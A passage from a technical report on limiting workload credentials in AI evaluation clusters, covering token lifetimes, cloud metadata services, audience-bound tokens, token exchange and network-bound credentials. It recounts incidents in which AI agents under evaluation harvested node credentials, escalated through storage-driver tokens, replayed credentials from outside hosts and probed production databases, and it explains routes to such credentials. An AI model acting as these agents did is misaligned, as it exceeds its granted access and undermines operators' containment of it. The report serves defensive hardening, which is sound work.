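| 5 minutes | 4 minutes | 1 minute | 2,500 |
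| 1 hour | 48 minutes | 12 minutes | 208 |
| 12 hours | 9 hours 36 minutes | 2 hours 24 minutes | 17 |

If the issuer goes down just as a workload is due to renew its token, the workload keeps access only until that token expires. With five-minute tokens, the first workloads could lose access after one minute, and all 10,000 would have lost it after five. With one-hour tokens, the operators would have 12 minutes to fix the issuer before any workload lost access. Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho recommend separate tokens for separate services, which multiplies the number of renewals. An hour seems a sensible compromise for many long-running workloads, because five-minute tokens give little extra protection against a thief who can renew them.

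An overload can also come from inside. Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho warn that a flood of requests to the local service that issues credentials may stop other workloads from getting theirs. An agent that repeatedly requests tokens could cause this accidentally, and the shorter the credential lifetime, the sooner the other workloads would lose access.

Renewal only helps if the application picks up the new token. Kubernetes leaves this to the application, and its documentation suggests that reloading the token file every five minutes is often enough. A one-hour token renewed at 80% of its lifetime has 12 minutes left, which covers that schedule. But with a five-minute token, an application that reads the file just before renewal gets a token that expires in one minute, and doesn't read the file again for five. At 80% renewal, a five-minute reloading schedule needs a token lifetime of at least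 25 minutes. Huawei Cloud's *Service Account Token Security Improvement* (2022) also warned customers that reloading could fail with outdated Kubernetes clients.

Short lifetimes work particularly poorly for credentials in environment variables because the platform can't update the variables after a program starts. A token in an environment variable has to last as long as the program runs, unless the program can get a new one another way. Operators therefore have a reason to put long-lived credentials in environment variables, the delivery method that exposed Hugging Face's production credentials on July 11.

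## Why should a workload be unable to obtain its node's credentials?

Every pod on a cloud node runs alongside a source of the node's credentials. An agent that can reach this source can keep collecting fresh credentials for as long as it controls the pod. Those credentials usually allow actions unrelated to the pod's job.

### What the metadata service is for

Software on a cloud machine uses the metadata service to look up details such as the machine's identifier, location and network settings. The service also supplies temporary credentials for the role the operator attached to the machine. At the largest cloud providers, the service has the fixed address 169.254.169.254, which works only from the machine itself.

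A node needs those credentials before it can run any pods. In EKS, the Kubernetes service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), a node has to find its cluster, attach a network interface and assign addresses to pods, according to AWS's *Restrict the use of host networking and block access to instance metadata*. AWS's *Amazon EKS node IAM role* also lists permissions to look up machines on the network and use container images. Storage drivers may also read the metadata service to find which machine should receive a disk. The service lets a node do all this without anyone storing a password on it.

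The service is vulnerable because it identifies the machine but can't tell which program on it sent the request. Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho write that this way of delivering credentials relies heavily on network isolation. A pod normally sends its traffic through its node, so unless something blocks the request, the service returns the node's credentials to the pod just as it would to the node's own software.

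According to AWS's *Identity and Access Management*, every pod on a standard EKS node can in effect attach and detach network interfaces, assign and remove addresses, and download images from the account's registry. An evaluation container needs none of these permissions. An agent that had them might disconnect other workloads or search private images for passwords. SUSE's *Kubernetes Security Best Practices* warns that the metadata service can also contain the kubelet's credentials, if the node's setup data included them.

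On EKS, the node's cloud credentials also give access to the cluster. A caller signs a request that asks AWS to identify it, then sends the signed request to the cluster's control server as a token. The control server has AWS check the signature and identify the role that signed it, then looks up that role's Kubernetes groups. A node's role belongs to the groups for nodes. Each token lasts 15 minutes, but anyone holding the cloud credentials can make more while those credentials remain valid. Trackr points out that this check worked correctly at Hugging Face, where the stolen credentials did belong to a node.

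### The Capital One breach and Amazon's second version

In 2019 an attacker took personal data on about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada from Capital One, a US bank. The attacker used server-side request forgery, which gets a program to contact an address that the attacker can't reach directly. A misconfigured web application firewall in Amazon's cloud sent the attacker's request to the metadata service, which replied with temporary credentials for the firewall's role. Those credentials allowed the attacker to list and read the bank's storage.

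Later that year Amazon introduced a second version of its service, IMDSv2. A caller must first request a session token and specify how long it should last. The caller does this with a PUT request, a type of web request normally used to upload data. The service returns the token, and the caller includes it in every later request. Most request-forgery flaws let an outsider choose the address but not the type of request or its headers, so the outsider can't get a session token.

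An agent with a command line can send any type of request. dylanmtaylor (2025) points out in *Blocking Instance Metadata Service Access from Kubernetes Pods* that an attacker who runs code in a container can send the PUT request too. Elastic, a security software company, reports that at Hugging Face the agents first tried request forgery against the metadata service, but a list of permitted addresses stopped them. They collected node credentials once they could run code on a worker.

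Amazon's other change limits how far the session token can travel. Every network packet carries a counter that each forwarding device reduces by one, discarding the packet if the counter reaches zero. The operator sets the starting value, called the hop limit, for the reply that contains the session token. A limit of 1 is enough for the reply to reach software running directly on the node. An ordinary pod has its own network inside the node, so the node has to forward the reply once more, which requires a limit of 2.

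With a limit of 1, an agent in an ordinary pod can send the PUT request but never receives the token. A pod that uses host networking shares the node's network, so it still receives the token.

The operator also has to turn off version 1, because the hop limit applies only to the session token, which version 1 doesn't need. AWS notes that when a pod's request for a session token times out, its software may fall back to version 1 automatically. Requiring version 2 alone is not enough, because a pod can still use it when the hop limit is 2. Datadog's *EKS cluster allows pods to steal worker nodes' AWS credentials* therefore tells operators to require version 2 and set the limit to 1.

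| Who sends the request | Version 1 allowed | Version 2 required, hop limit 2 | Version 2 required, hop limit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider using request forgery through an ordinary pod | Gets node credentials | Usually fails | Fails |
| An agent running commands in an ordinary pod | Gets node credentials | Gets node credentials | Fails |
| An agent running commands in a pod with host networking | Gets node credentials | Gets node credentials | Gets node credentials |
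| An agent with full control of the node | Gets node credentials | Gets node credentials | Gets node credentials |

Amazon's defaults for Kubernetes often leave the metadata service open to pods. An ordinary Amazon virtual machine has a hop limit of 1, but AWS writes that nodes created with its eksctl tool or official templates accept both versions of the service and have a limit of 2. In *Kubernetes AWS EKS 130 Update Considerations ENG*, bitofsky writes that the newer Amazon Linux 2023 machine image requires version 2 but also sets the limit to 2 so that containers can use the service. AWS-managed node groups can have different settings, so an operator should check the nodes themselves.

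Operators also raise the limit to fix faults. HCL Software describes raising it because a storage driver could not read the metadata service and pods were left waiting to start. The limit applies to the whole machine, so raising it for one driver opens the service to every pod on that machine. If the driver can run with host networking, the operator can keep the limit at 1.

### Blocking the route from pods

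A Kubernetes network policy can stop pods from contacting the metadata service's address, but only if the cluster's network software enforces it. AWS names its own network plugin and Calico as two that can. Microsoft's *Best practices for cluster security and upgrades in Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS)* recommends adding such a policy to every namespace, or division of the cluster, that holds user workloads. It is safer to add the policy automatically, because pods in a namespace created without it can still reach the service.

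All pods in AKS, Microsoft's Kubernetes service, can reach the metadata service by default. Microsoft's *Block pod access to the Azure Instance Metadata Service (IMDS) endpoint (preview)* describes an optional setting that blocks this access across a cluster. Microsoft labels the setting a preview that is not meant for production, and it does not support Windows nodes. Operators also can't turn it on in clusters with certain add-ons, including Azure Machine Learning, Azure Policy and Microsoft's AI toolchain operator, so some AI clusters will have to rely on network policies instead. On an existing cluster, the block takes effect only after the operator reinstalls the nodes' system image.

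The hop limit and Microsoft's setting don't restrict pods that use host networking, and network policies often don't either. AWS recommends forbidding untrusted pods from using host networking. An admission controller, which checks a new pod's settings before the cluster accepts it, can enforce this. Evaluation containers rarely need host networking, so the ban should disrupt few of them.

AWS advises against turning off the metadata service for the whole machine because the node's own software needs the service, including the component that responds when Amazon is about to shut a machine down.

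### Giving each workload its own identity

Blocking the route breaks any workload that relies on the node's role, so the operator first has to give that workload its own credentials.

AWS offers two ways to give a pod its own credentials, both of which attach a role to a Kubernetes service account. With the older method, IAM Roles for Service Accounts, the pod exchanges its Kubernetes token for temporary credentials. With the newer one, EKS Pod Identity, a helper program on each node makes the exchange. AWS recommends Pod Identity unless the operator specifically needs the older method. With either, each application should have its own service account and role. With the older method, the role's trust policy should also name the exact service account, because a policy that names only a namespace lets every pod there take on the role.

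Giving a pod its own role doesn't remove its access to the node's role. AWS explains that a pod's software tries the pod's own role first, but the pod can still inherit the node's permissions. An ordinary program stops when it finds working credentials, but an agent can keep looking and collect both sets. If the operator leaves the route to the node's credentials open, separate identities make the workload's normal requests safer but don't limit such an agent.

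Google's Kubernetes service, GKE, solves both problems with one feature. Google Cloud's *About Workload Identity Federation for GKE* describes a replacement metadata server that runs on every node. It works as follows:

1. A pod requests a cloud token from the usual metadata address.
2. The replacement server intercepts the request and gets a Kubernetes token for the pod's service account.
3. It exchanges that token for a Google Cloud access token, which lasts one hour by default, and returns it to the pod.

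An agent in the pod can still request tokens, but it gets only its own workload's tokens. According to Google Cloud's *Protecting cluster metadata*, Google's older feature, metadata concealment, never restricted access to the node's service account, and Google now tells customers to use the newer feature in all situations.

By default, a standard GKE node gives its pods full access to its metadata server, according to Trend Micro's security checks. Turning on protection for a cluster covers new groups of nodes, but the operator has to update each existing group, according to Tenable's *5.4.1 Ensure the GKE Metadata Server is Enabled*. Even then, pods with host networking can generally still reach the node's original metadata server, and Google's built-in logging and monitoring agents continue to use the node's account.

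Google's system identifies a workload by its project, namespace and service account name, without distinguishing between clusters. If an evaluation cluster and a production cluster share a project and use the same names, any permission given to the production workload also applies to the evaluation workload. Google Cloud recommends separate projects, or at least distinct namespace names.

The replacement server also uses more memory as the number of service accounts grows, and the kubelet may shut it down when there are more than 3,000. An operator who creates an account for every evaluation run and never deletes the old ones could reach that number.

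On AKS, pods that used to get credentials from the metadata service can use Microsoft Entra Workload ID instead. Some clusters don't support separate workload identities, such as the basic cluster dylanmtaylor runs in Oracle's cloud. A program there that fetches passwords from outside the cluster has to use the node's identity, so the node's credentials must be able to read those passwords. Any other pod that reached the metadata service could read them too. Blocking access to the metadata service matters most in a cluster like this, but the operator has to exempt the program that fetches the passwords.

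### Reducing what the node's credentials allow

The node's role needs some permissions, but an operator can move others to separate roles. AWS recommends attaching its networking policy to a role that only the network plugin uses. An agent with the node's credentials then couldn't use them to detach network interfaces. The operator can also limit image downloads to the images that the node's pods need.

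A narrower role still helps if an agent gets past the network block, as the limits on the node's cloud role did at Hugging Face.

But removing cloud permissions doesn't change what the node can do in the cluster. The EKS control server looks up which role signed the request, regardless of that role's cloud permissions, so agents at Hugging Face could still get the storage driver's tokens. An operator has to restrict Kubernetes permissions separately, both for nodes and for the service accounts whose tokens a node can request.

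### Microsoft's 86-second breach

*Breached in 86 seconds* (Sharma and Sedai, 2026) describes how a malicious software package reached a pod running an AI model. Identity credentials left the cluster 86 seconds later. The attacker did not exploit a listed software vulnerability or escape from the container.

Sharma and Sedai, security researchers at Microsoft, say they reconstructed the breach from AKS telemetry, and they present the 86 seconds as a measurement from an incident. But they don't name a victim, give a date, or say whether the telemetry came from a customer's cluster or from an attack staged for research. This is also a single case, so it doesn't show how long these thefts usually take.

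If the figure is roughly right, responders would have little chance of stopping such a theft by hand. Even a five-minute token issued at the start would have remained valid for more than three and a half minutes after the credentials got out.

The theft would also be hard to detect. Sharma and Sedai report that legitimate AI workloads and attackers send requests to the same metadata address with the same headers. Pods in AI clusters install packages at runtime thousands of times a day, and security teams have learned to ignore these installs.

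Blocking the route to the metadata service would make detection easier on AKS and EKS. Once ordinary pods have their own identities and no reason to contact the service, any attempt is worth an alert. This works less well on GKE, where pods get their own tokens from the same address.

Sharma and Sedai also cite a finding from Microsoft's threat intelligence work that 51% of the workload identities observed in production were completely inactive. An operator could probably remove many of these without affecting any workload, and an agent could then not obtain credentials for them.

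Their report adds that in AI clusters, nodes with GPUs, the processors that run most AI models, often need privileged containers, which have far more control over the node than ordinary ones. An attacker who takes over such a container often has access to the node already.

### What root access on the node gives back

Root is the account with full control of a machine. Root inside an ordinary container is not root on the node, but an agent can gain root on the node through a privileged container or an operating system flaw.

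With root access on the node, the agent can reach the metadata service again. It can send its request from the node's own network, where a hop limit of 1 still lets the reply arrive. It can also change the node's firewall rules. Microsoft warns that someone with a shell on an AKS node can modify the rules that block the metadata service, and that the original rules return only when the node restarts or is reimaged.

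The agent also gains access to the credentials of the other pods on the node. The kubelet delivers each pod's tokens through the node, so root can read them and any later replacements. Root can also read the pods' environment variables and any private keys in their memory.

Separate identities don't prevent this. With EKS Pod Identity, for example, the helper program needs a pod's token and the node's role to get that pod's cloud credentials, and anyone with root on the node has both.

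In the notation used earlier for reach, let $c_n$ be the node's own credentials, $P(n)$ the pods on node $n$, and $C_p$ the credentials held by pod $p$. Root on the node then gives an agent at least

$$R(c_n) \cup \bigcup_{p \in P(n)} \bigcup_{c \in C_p} R(c)$$

Suppose a node runs 20 evaluation pods, each of which can write only its own results, and one pod that can publish models to customers. If each pod has its own identity and cannot reach the node's credentials, an agent in an evaluation pod can change only that pod's results. An agent that becomes root on the node can change all 20 sets of results and publish a model.

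Pod placement is therefore part of credential scoping. An operator can reserve some nodes for evaluation and keep pods with more powerful credentials off them. In the example, if the publishing pod were moved to another node, an agent with root could change the 20 sets of results but not publish anything. If evaluation pods run on every node, every pod with powerful credentials shares a machine with an agent.

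Even a dedicated node runs some pods besides the evaluation, commonly network plugins and storage drivers, and their tokens are on the node too. The operator should give these pods narrower permissions than the storage driver had at Hugging Face. AWS also advises turning off the automatic delivery of Kubernetes tokens to applications that don't use the Kubernetes interface, which leaves fewer tokens on the node for an agent to find.

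Giving every run its own node is expensive. If a node has eight GPUs and a run needs one, seven sit idle. Runs can instead share a physical machine, each in a virtual-machine sandbox with its own operating system. An agent that becomes root inside its sandbox controls only that virtual machine unless it can also break out. The other runs' tokens and the physical machine's credentials are kept outside that virtual machine.

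This protection depends on which credentials the operator gives the virtual machine. A virtual machine that joins the cluster as a node needs a node's credentials, and a process with root access inside it can take them. A sandbox that only runs an agent's commands doesn't have to join the cluster and usually doesn't need a cloud role.

Controls that run outside the virtual machine can still work after an agent becomes root inside it. That is probably why OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the agent's direct connection to the internet on July 9.

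## How does naming an audience and a target limit a token?

An agent that can't obtain its node's credentials can still use the tokens its workload needs. Removing those tokens would stop the work, but the operator can limit each one to a single service and, within that service, to the resource the run is meant to use.

### The audience check, step by step

Suppose an evaluation container has to download a package.

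1. The container asks the issuer for a token and names the package store in its request.
2. The issuer looks up whether this workload may have a token for the package store. If not, it refuses.
3. The issuer writes the store's name into the token's audience field and signs the token.
4. The container sends the token to the package store, which finds its own name in the audience field and goes on to check the permissions. Every other service must refuse the token.

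The audience field can hold one name or a list of names, and a name has to match exactly, including capital letters. The field is optional, so a service could follow the token standard by Jones and colleagues and still accept a token that names no audience. Its developers should make it reject those tokens too.

A container can include a parameter called `resource` in the step 1 request. *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0* (Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig) added this parameter to OAuth, a widely used framework for issuing access tokens. Its value is a full address, such as `https://packages.example/`. If the container leaves the parameter out, the issuer may either assume a default service or refuse the request. Refusing is safer, because a program whose author forgot the parameter then fails immediately instead of getting a token for a service that nobody chose.

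Campbell and colleagues recommend naming the service by its real network address where possible. The container can then check that it is sending the token to the service it named, which makes it harder for a fake package store to collect tokens meant for the real one.

Step 2 matters most when an agent controls the container, because the agent can send the issuer the same kind of request as the workload and name any service. If the issuer grants every request, the agent can collect a token for each service, and the audience check achieves very little. Campbell and colleagues let the issuer's policy determine which services a caller may name, so the operator has to write a policy that lists only the services this workload needs.

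Refresh tokens can also be broader than the access tokens that come with them. In one of Campbell and colleagues' examples, a program is approved to use a calendar service and a contacts service. It requests an access token for the calendar alone, but the refresh token it receives covers both services, and the program later uses that refresh token to get an access token for the contacts. Someone who copied the refresh token could therefore use both services if the issuer let them redeem it, whereas the first access token would only let them use the calendar.

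### What a correct audience leaves open

The audience determines which service accepts a token. The permissions determine which actions the token allows there, and on which resources. The target is the resource the run is meant to reach, but the permissions may cover far more. For example, a token for the right storage service with permission to write files can write to every bucket unless it is limited to the run's own.

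At Hugging Face, agents used the storage driver's tokens to access the cluster's control server. An audience check would not have stopped them, because the driver needed access to the same server for its own work. The damage came from the permission to create pods anywhere in the cluster.

An operator can set the target in the token's permissions, the service's policy or the audience. For services that several customers share, Campbell and colleagues recommend naming an address that identifies the customer. An operator could identify an evaluation run in the same way, with an audience such as `https://storage.example/run-4127/`.

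This works only if the issuer and the storage service both use the whole address. The issuer may replace the requested address with a more general one, and if it writes just `https://storage.example/` into the token, the token is no longer limited to one run. The same happens if the storage service compares only the first part of the address. An operator can check for the first problem by decoding a token, and for the second by trying the token on another run's bucket.

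### Counting what each token opens

In a hypothetical organisation, the package store has 40 repositories, the storage service has 500 buckets (one per run), and the cluster has 20 namespaces. Each service allows a caller to read, write or delete. An evaluation container needs three combinations of service, action and resource: to read one repository, write to one bucket, and read the status of its own job in one namespace.

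The simplest arrangement is one shared token that all three services accept. Campbell and colleagues point out that a request for several services and several permissions is in effect a request for every permission at every service. If the token allows the actions $P$ at the services $A$, and service $a$ has $q_a$ resources, the number of combinations is

$$N = |P| \sum_{a \in A} q_a = 3 \times (40 + 500 + 20) = 1{,}680$$

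Removing the delete permission still leaves 1,120 combinations of action and resource. If the operator also limits the token to the right repository, bucket and namespace, it allows six, because both reading and writing apply to all three resources. Three of the six are unnecessary, including writing to the package repository, which could let an agent change software that other workloads install.

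The next table compares the shared token with three separate ones.

| Arrangement | Package store | Storage service | Cluster interface | Most that one stolen token opens | All tokens together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared token, all actions | 120 | 1,500 | 60 | 1,680 | 1,680 |
| One shared token, read and write | 80 | 1,000 | 40 | 1,120 | 1,120 |
| Three tokens, limited by audience only | 120 | 1,500 | 60 | 1,500 | 1,680 |
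| Three tokens, limited by audience and action | 40 | 500 | 20 | 500 | 560 |
| Three tokens, limited by audience, action and target | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Splitting the token by audience alone does not restrict an agent in the container, which can take all three tokens and still has 1,680 combinations. The limits on actions and targets account for the entire reduction to three. Separate audiences make those limits easier to set, because the operator can allow writing at one service without allowing it at the others. They also help when a single token leaks into a log, particularly if that token is for the package store or the cluster.

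All combinations count equally here, but some give an agent more access than others. Creating a pod in one namespace could give it more access than reading all 500 buckets would, if the pod can obtain further credentials.

### Audience-bound tokens in Kubernetes

Kubernetes can give one pod several tokens, each with its own audience and lifetime. Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho recommend that each token have a single audience. A token that the pod will exchange with an outside issuer should name only that issuer as its audience.

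If nobody specifies an audience, Kubernetes uses the control server's default audiences, so the control server accepts the token. A developer might read this default token from its file and send it to the package store. If the store checks only the signature and expiry, everything appears to work. But the store can now send the token to the control server and act as the workload.

Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho's draft forbids including the Kubernetes server in the audience of a token that a workload uses anywhere other than the Kubernetes interface.

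In the July incident, agents ran commands inside OpenAI's Artifactory and could probably have read tokens that workloads sent to it, so a workload shouldn't rely on the package store to keep its tokens safe. A token addressed only to Artifactory would have been little use elsewhere, provided other services checked the audience. A default Kubernetes token might have let the agents into the cluster as the workload that sent it.

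A pod that holds a token for the control server may also be able to request tokens for other audiences. Cluster policy can restrict which audiences it may request, and an operator who gives each pod narrow tokens should set that restriction too. Many evaluation containers don't need to contact the control server, so they don't need the cluster token. In the counting example, leaving it out would reduce the three combinations to two.

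### Missing checks and shared names

A missing audience check resembles the unenforced key restriction behind the email thefts, and it is easy to overlook. A developer might use a software library to verify a token's signature but never specify the expected audience. Legitimate requests still succeed, so nobody has a reason to look for the fault.

The operator can test whether a service checks a token's audience by sending it a valid token made for a different service, then a valid token with no audience. The service should refuse both.

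A service that checks the audience correctly can still accept a token meant for another service with the same name. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues for trading one token for another, requires audience names to be unique only within one issuer, so two clusters with separate issuers can both have a service called `results-store`. If the production store trusts the evaluation cluster's signing key as well as its own, it will accept a token meant for the evaluation store, because the signature is valid and the name matches.

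In Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho's example Kubernetes token, both the issuer and the audience are `https://kubernetes.default.svc`, an internal address that many clusters use. They also warn that on platforms with several tenants, different tenants might be able to configure the same issuer name. A service that compares only names could then confuse one tenant's tokens with another's.

Separate signing keys prevent this confusion if each service accepts only the keys it needs. Operators should also give each copy of a service its own audience, such as `https://results.eval.example` and `https://results.prod.example`. Otherwise one token can give access to several clusters, much as the shared connector credential did at Hugging Face.

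A service can accept the wrong kind of token even when the token names the right audience. The same issuer may create access tokens, refresh tokens and statements of identity for one service. Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho recommend that issuers state a token's kind in its header and that services check it, so that they don't accept a refresh token as an access token.

### Services that forward their caller's token

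A service often has to call another service to complete a request. Suppose an agent uses a search tool that reads files from the storage service. The easiest way to build the tool is to have it forward the agent's token to storage.

If storage checks the audience, it will refuse a token addressed to the search tool. The developer may then be tempted to turn off the check or to issue tokens that name both services. Without the check, storage would also accept tokens meant for any other service that uses the same issuer. If a token names both services, whichever one receives it can use it to access the other as the caller. An attacker who takes over the search tool could therefore use its callers' tokens at the storage service. Campbell and colleagues write that tokens with several audiences need a high degree of trust between everyone involved.

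AI applications often face this problem because they use many tools. Many of them connect to those tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard in which the application's side is the client and the tool's side is the server. MCP's *Security Best Practices* warns against "token passthrough", in which a server accepts tokens without checking that they were meant for it and passes them on to another service.

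The current rules, dated 28 July 2026, require the following:

- According to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the client must name the server in the `resource` parameter whenever it requests authorization or a token, even if the issuer doesn't support the parameter.
- The server must accept only tokens meant for it. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires it to find its name in the audience or to verify in some other way that it is the intended recipient.
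- The server must not forward the client's token. If it calls another service, it must use a separate token from that service's issuer.

These rules would prevent the search tool from forwarding the agent's token, but they don't cover every MCP server. Authorization is optional in MCP. Servers that communicate with the client through standard input and output are told to get credentials from their environment instead, in practice often from environment variables. If an issuer ignores the `resource` parameter, its tokens may have no audience that the server can check.

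The Model Context Protocol specification is also much stricter about audience than about permissions. When a server refuses a request because the token lacks a permission, the client can ask for a new token. The client should request the missing permission and every permission it requested before, so that earlier operations keep working. For example, a client with `files:read` that now needs `files:write` should ask for both.

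Over a long session, an agent's token could therefore accumulate every permission that any of its tasks needed. The issuer can refuse some requests for more permissions, so an operator should set a maximum for each workload at the issuer.

### Trading one token for another

Token exchange lets a service call another service without forwarding its caller's token. For example, the results store could use it when it has to record each new file in a separate index database.

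1. The container sends a file to the results store, along with a token for that store.
2. The results store sends the container's token to the issuer, proves its own identity with its own credential, and asks for a token for the index database.
3. The issuer verifies both credentials, checks its policy, and returns a new token addressed to the database.
4. The results store uses the new token to add the record.

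In a similar example in Jones and colleagues' exchange standard, the new token lasts one minute. The original token normally remains valid after the exchange, and cancelling it doesn't automatically cancel the new one, so responders may have to deal with both.

If the new token identifies only the container, the database can't detect that the results store made the request. The issuer can add an `act` field naming the results store as the party acting for the container, which makes the database's logs more useful to an investigator.

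Token exchange can also remove the limits the operator put on the original token. The standard leaves the trust model to whoever runs the issuer, and a badly written policy may let the issuer return a token that allows more than the original did.

Suppose an agent has a token that can only read one package repository. The token's subject is a service account that all 500 evaluation runs share, and this account can write to all 500 results buckets. The agent sends the package token to the issuer and asks for a storage token. If the issuer checks the account's permissions instead of the presented token's, it will issue a token for all 500 buckets. The package token directly allows only one combination, but an agent holding it can now reach at least 501 combinations.

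The rule that prevents this is that an exchange may keep or reduce what a token allows but must never add to it. Calls to another service need a little more care, because the new token has a different audience and so can't be a strict subset of the old one. Let $N(t)$ be the combinations that the original token $t$ allows. For each combination $x$, let $B(x)$ be what the operator has listed as necessary to carry it out. The new token $t'$ must then satisfy

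$$N(t') \subseteq \bigcup_{x \in N(t)} B(x)$$

If no other service is involved, $B(x)$ contains only $x$, and the new token can allow only what the old one did. For the results store, $x$ might be writing a file to run 4127's bucket, and $B(x)$ would also contain adding a record for that run to the index. For any action $x$ that the package token allows, $B(x)$ contains no storage actions, so the issuer would refuse the agent's request.

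Refresh tokens need the same rule. Campbell and colleagues allow an issuer's policy to limit later requests to the services in the original approval or a subset of them, but they don't require it, so operators should check that their issuer does this.

A platform token often only identifies the workload and has no permissions to compare, so the administrator's rule for that identity has to set the maximum. OpenAI's exchange service for customers works this way. It checks that the incoming token has the expected audience and requires the caller to name the one service account to use. The new token can't allow more than that account does, and the rule can't grant permissions for OpenAI's administrative interface. OpenAI doesn't return a refresh token, so the workload has to pass all the checks again at each renewal.

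The issuer also needs to know who is asking. Jones and colleagues let each operator decide whether callers must prove their identity, but warn that without this proof, anyone with a stolen token can exchange it for others. If callers do prove their identity, the issuer can allow only the service named in a token's audience to exchange it. An agent that copied the container's results token could not then exchange it. If the agent took over the results store, it could exchange every token the store received, but only for access to the index records that the operator had listed.

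## How can a credential be made useless outside its network or machine?

A token limited to one service and one target still works for anyone who copies it, unless the service also checks something the thief can't copy. The service can check network location, accepting the token only from a stated address range, private network or private endpoint. It can also require the caller to prove possession of a private key tied to the token.

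Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho recommend proof of possession for workload credentials. Where a platform or service doesn't support it, they tell operators to compensate with shorter lifetimes, stricter audiences and network limits such as an address allowlist. Many cloud metadata services issue bearer tokens, so network limits are often the first limits operators can use.

### Network conditions in Amazon's cloud

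A virtual private cloud (VPC) is a customer's private network inside Amazon's cloud, AWS. A VPC endpoint connects that network to an Amazon service, such as storage, without using the public internet. When a request comes through an endpoint, AWS can identify the private network, the endpoint and the caller's private address, and an operator can write policies that test these values.

A request over the public internet has only a public address. Requests that come through an endpoint don't have one, according to AWS's *Use VPC condition keys to control federated access*. A policy that allows both routes therefore needs a separate condition for each.

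The simplest policy lists the networks from which a credential may be used. AWS's *Use scalable controls to help prevent access from unexpected networks* recommends such lists mainly for organisations with few accounts, because the lists become hard to maintain as networks multiply. AWS also offers a condition that accepts any endpoint belonging to the customer's organisation, though only some services support it. That condition blocks requests from outside the organisation's networks, but it would let an agent in an evaluation network use a production credential, since the evaluation and production networks belong to the same organisation.

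Amazon later added a virtual machine's private network and primary private address to the temporary credentials it receives for its role, according to AWS's *IAM Roles for Amazon EC2 now provide Credential Control Properties* (2023). A policy can compare these with the network and address of the request, so nobody has to list each allowed network and address in the policy.

### One policy and five requests

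AWS's *How to use policies to restrict where EC2 instance credentials can be used from* gives an example policy that denies any request made with a virtual machine's credentials unless the request comes from that machine's address and through an endpoint in its network. The policy exempts requests that an AWS service makes on the machine's behalf.

Suppose a training machine has the private address 10.0.1.20, and someone uses its credentials in five ways.

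| Request | Private network | Private address | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the training machine, through the endpoint | Matches | Matches | Passes |
| From another machine in the same network, 10.0.1.77 | Matches | Differs | Refused |
| From a rented server elsewhere on the internet | Missing | Missing | Refused |
| From the training machine, over the public internet | Missing | Missing | Refused |
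| From Athena, Amazon's query service, which reads storage for the training machine | Not compared | Not compared | Passes |

A request that passes still needs permission from the machine's role, because the policy can only take access away.

The policy blocks the fourth request, even though it is legitimate. Before turning the policy on, an operator has to set up an endpoint for every service the machine uses, or exempt the services that have none. One of AWS's examples exempts IAM, the service that manages users, roles and access keys. With that exemption, a thief anywhere on the internet could use a copied credential to create a long-lived access key if the machine's role can create access keys, so the role should not have that permission.

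Without the exemption for Amazon's own services, the training machine's query would fail, because Athena's request to storage doesn't come from 10.0.1.20. The exemption doesn't help an outsider much, because they would first have to send Athena a request, which the policy refuses.

Such exemptions are easy to get wrong. In April 2023 AWS corrected its own example so that machines could mount encrypted disks. AWS describes a similar fault with a simple address list, which blocks Amazon's virtual-machine service from decrypting the key for a customer's disk because the request doesn't come from a listed address.

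According to Delinea, agents replayed Hugging Face's node credentials from two hosting providers. A policy like this would have refused most of their cloud requests from there, but it would not have kept them out of the cluster, because AWS answers the signed request that identifies a node to an EKS cluster even if a policy denies it. To limit where a node can log in from, the operator has to restrict access to the cluster's control server, which EKS can close to the public internet or open only to listed addresses.

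### Credentials and requests that the conditions miss

Amazon's comparison works only for credentials issued to a virtual machine. A pod with its own role may get its cloud credentials by exchanging a Kubernetes token, and those credentials don't carry the machine's network and address. For these, the operator has to name the permitted network in the policy.

The operator can also limit where the exchange happens. AWS lets a role's trust policy accept an exchange only if it comes through an endpoint in a particular private network. A thief who copies the Kubernetes token to an outside server can't exchange it there. But the condition covers only the exchange, so the cloud credentials that the exchange produces need a separate network rule.

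A rule may not cover the public internet if it exempts requests with missing values. An example rule in AWS's documentation, labeled "DenyFederatedAccessOutsideVpc", refuses exchanges from the wrong private network but exempts any request that has no private network value, which includes every request over the public internet. AWS explains this below the example and recommends thorough testing before removing the exception. An operator who relied on the label would wrongly think the rule blocked outsiders. The role's trust policy still has to require the right network.

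The identifiers used in these checks may not be unique. AWS's 2023 article describes VPC identifiers as globally unique, but its newer documentation describes them as unique only within a region and recommends a longer identifier that includes the region and account. Private addresses repeat far more often because any network can use the same address, such as 10.0.1.20. AWS therefore advises against checking the private address without also checking the network.

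The network value also identifies the endpoint's VPC, which may not be the caller's. Many organisations connect several private networks and share one set of endpoints between them. A machine in one of the other networks then fails Amazon's comparison even though nobody has stolen its credentials. A policy that lists only the endpoint's network is too permissive, because it accepts callers from every network that can reach the endpoint.

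### Google's and Microsoft's controls, and private links

Google's closest control is VPC Service Controls. The operator sets a perimeter around a group of projects, and supported Google services reject requests from outside it, even those with a valid token, unless a rule allows the caller's address. The perimeter doesn't tie a token to the machine that received it, so a token copied from one machine can work on another inside the same perimeter.

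Microsoft's Conditional Access can refuse to issue a token to a workload identity that requests one from outside a specified address range. The check happens mostly at the issuer, so a thief who copies a token after it is issued may be able to use it elsewhere until it expires. At least until 2025, these policies also didn't cover managed identities, the accounts that Azure gives its own machines and services. An operator can compensate by restricting access at the receiving service, for example by having a storage account accept requests only from chosen networks or through a private endpoint.

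A private link can prevent a thief from presenting a credential. Delinea reports that agents twice tried to reach the production database behind Hugging Face's public platform, and both attempts timed out because of a private link and a list of allowed addresses. The agents could reach a different internal database from the nodes they controlled, and it accepted a password they had found in a worker's environment variables.

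### A token tied to a certificate

The internet standard RFC 8705, published in 2020, ties a token to a certificate. It uses mutual TLS, an encrypted connection in which both sides present a certificate and prove they hold the matching private key.

1. The workload opens a mutual TLS connection to the issuer and asks for a token.
2. The issuer computes a hash of the workload's certificate, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the certificate does. It writes the hash $h$ into the token and signs the token.
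3. The workload opens a mutual TLS connection to the package store with the same certificate and sends the token.
4. The store checks the token as usual, then hashes the certificate from the connection. It accepts the request only if

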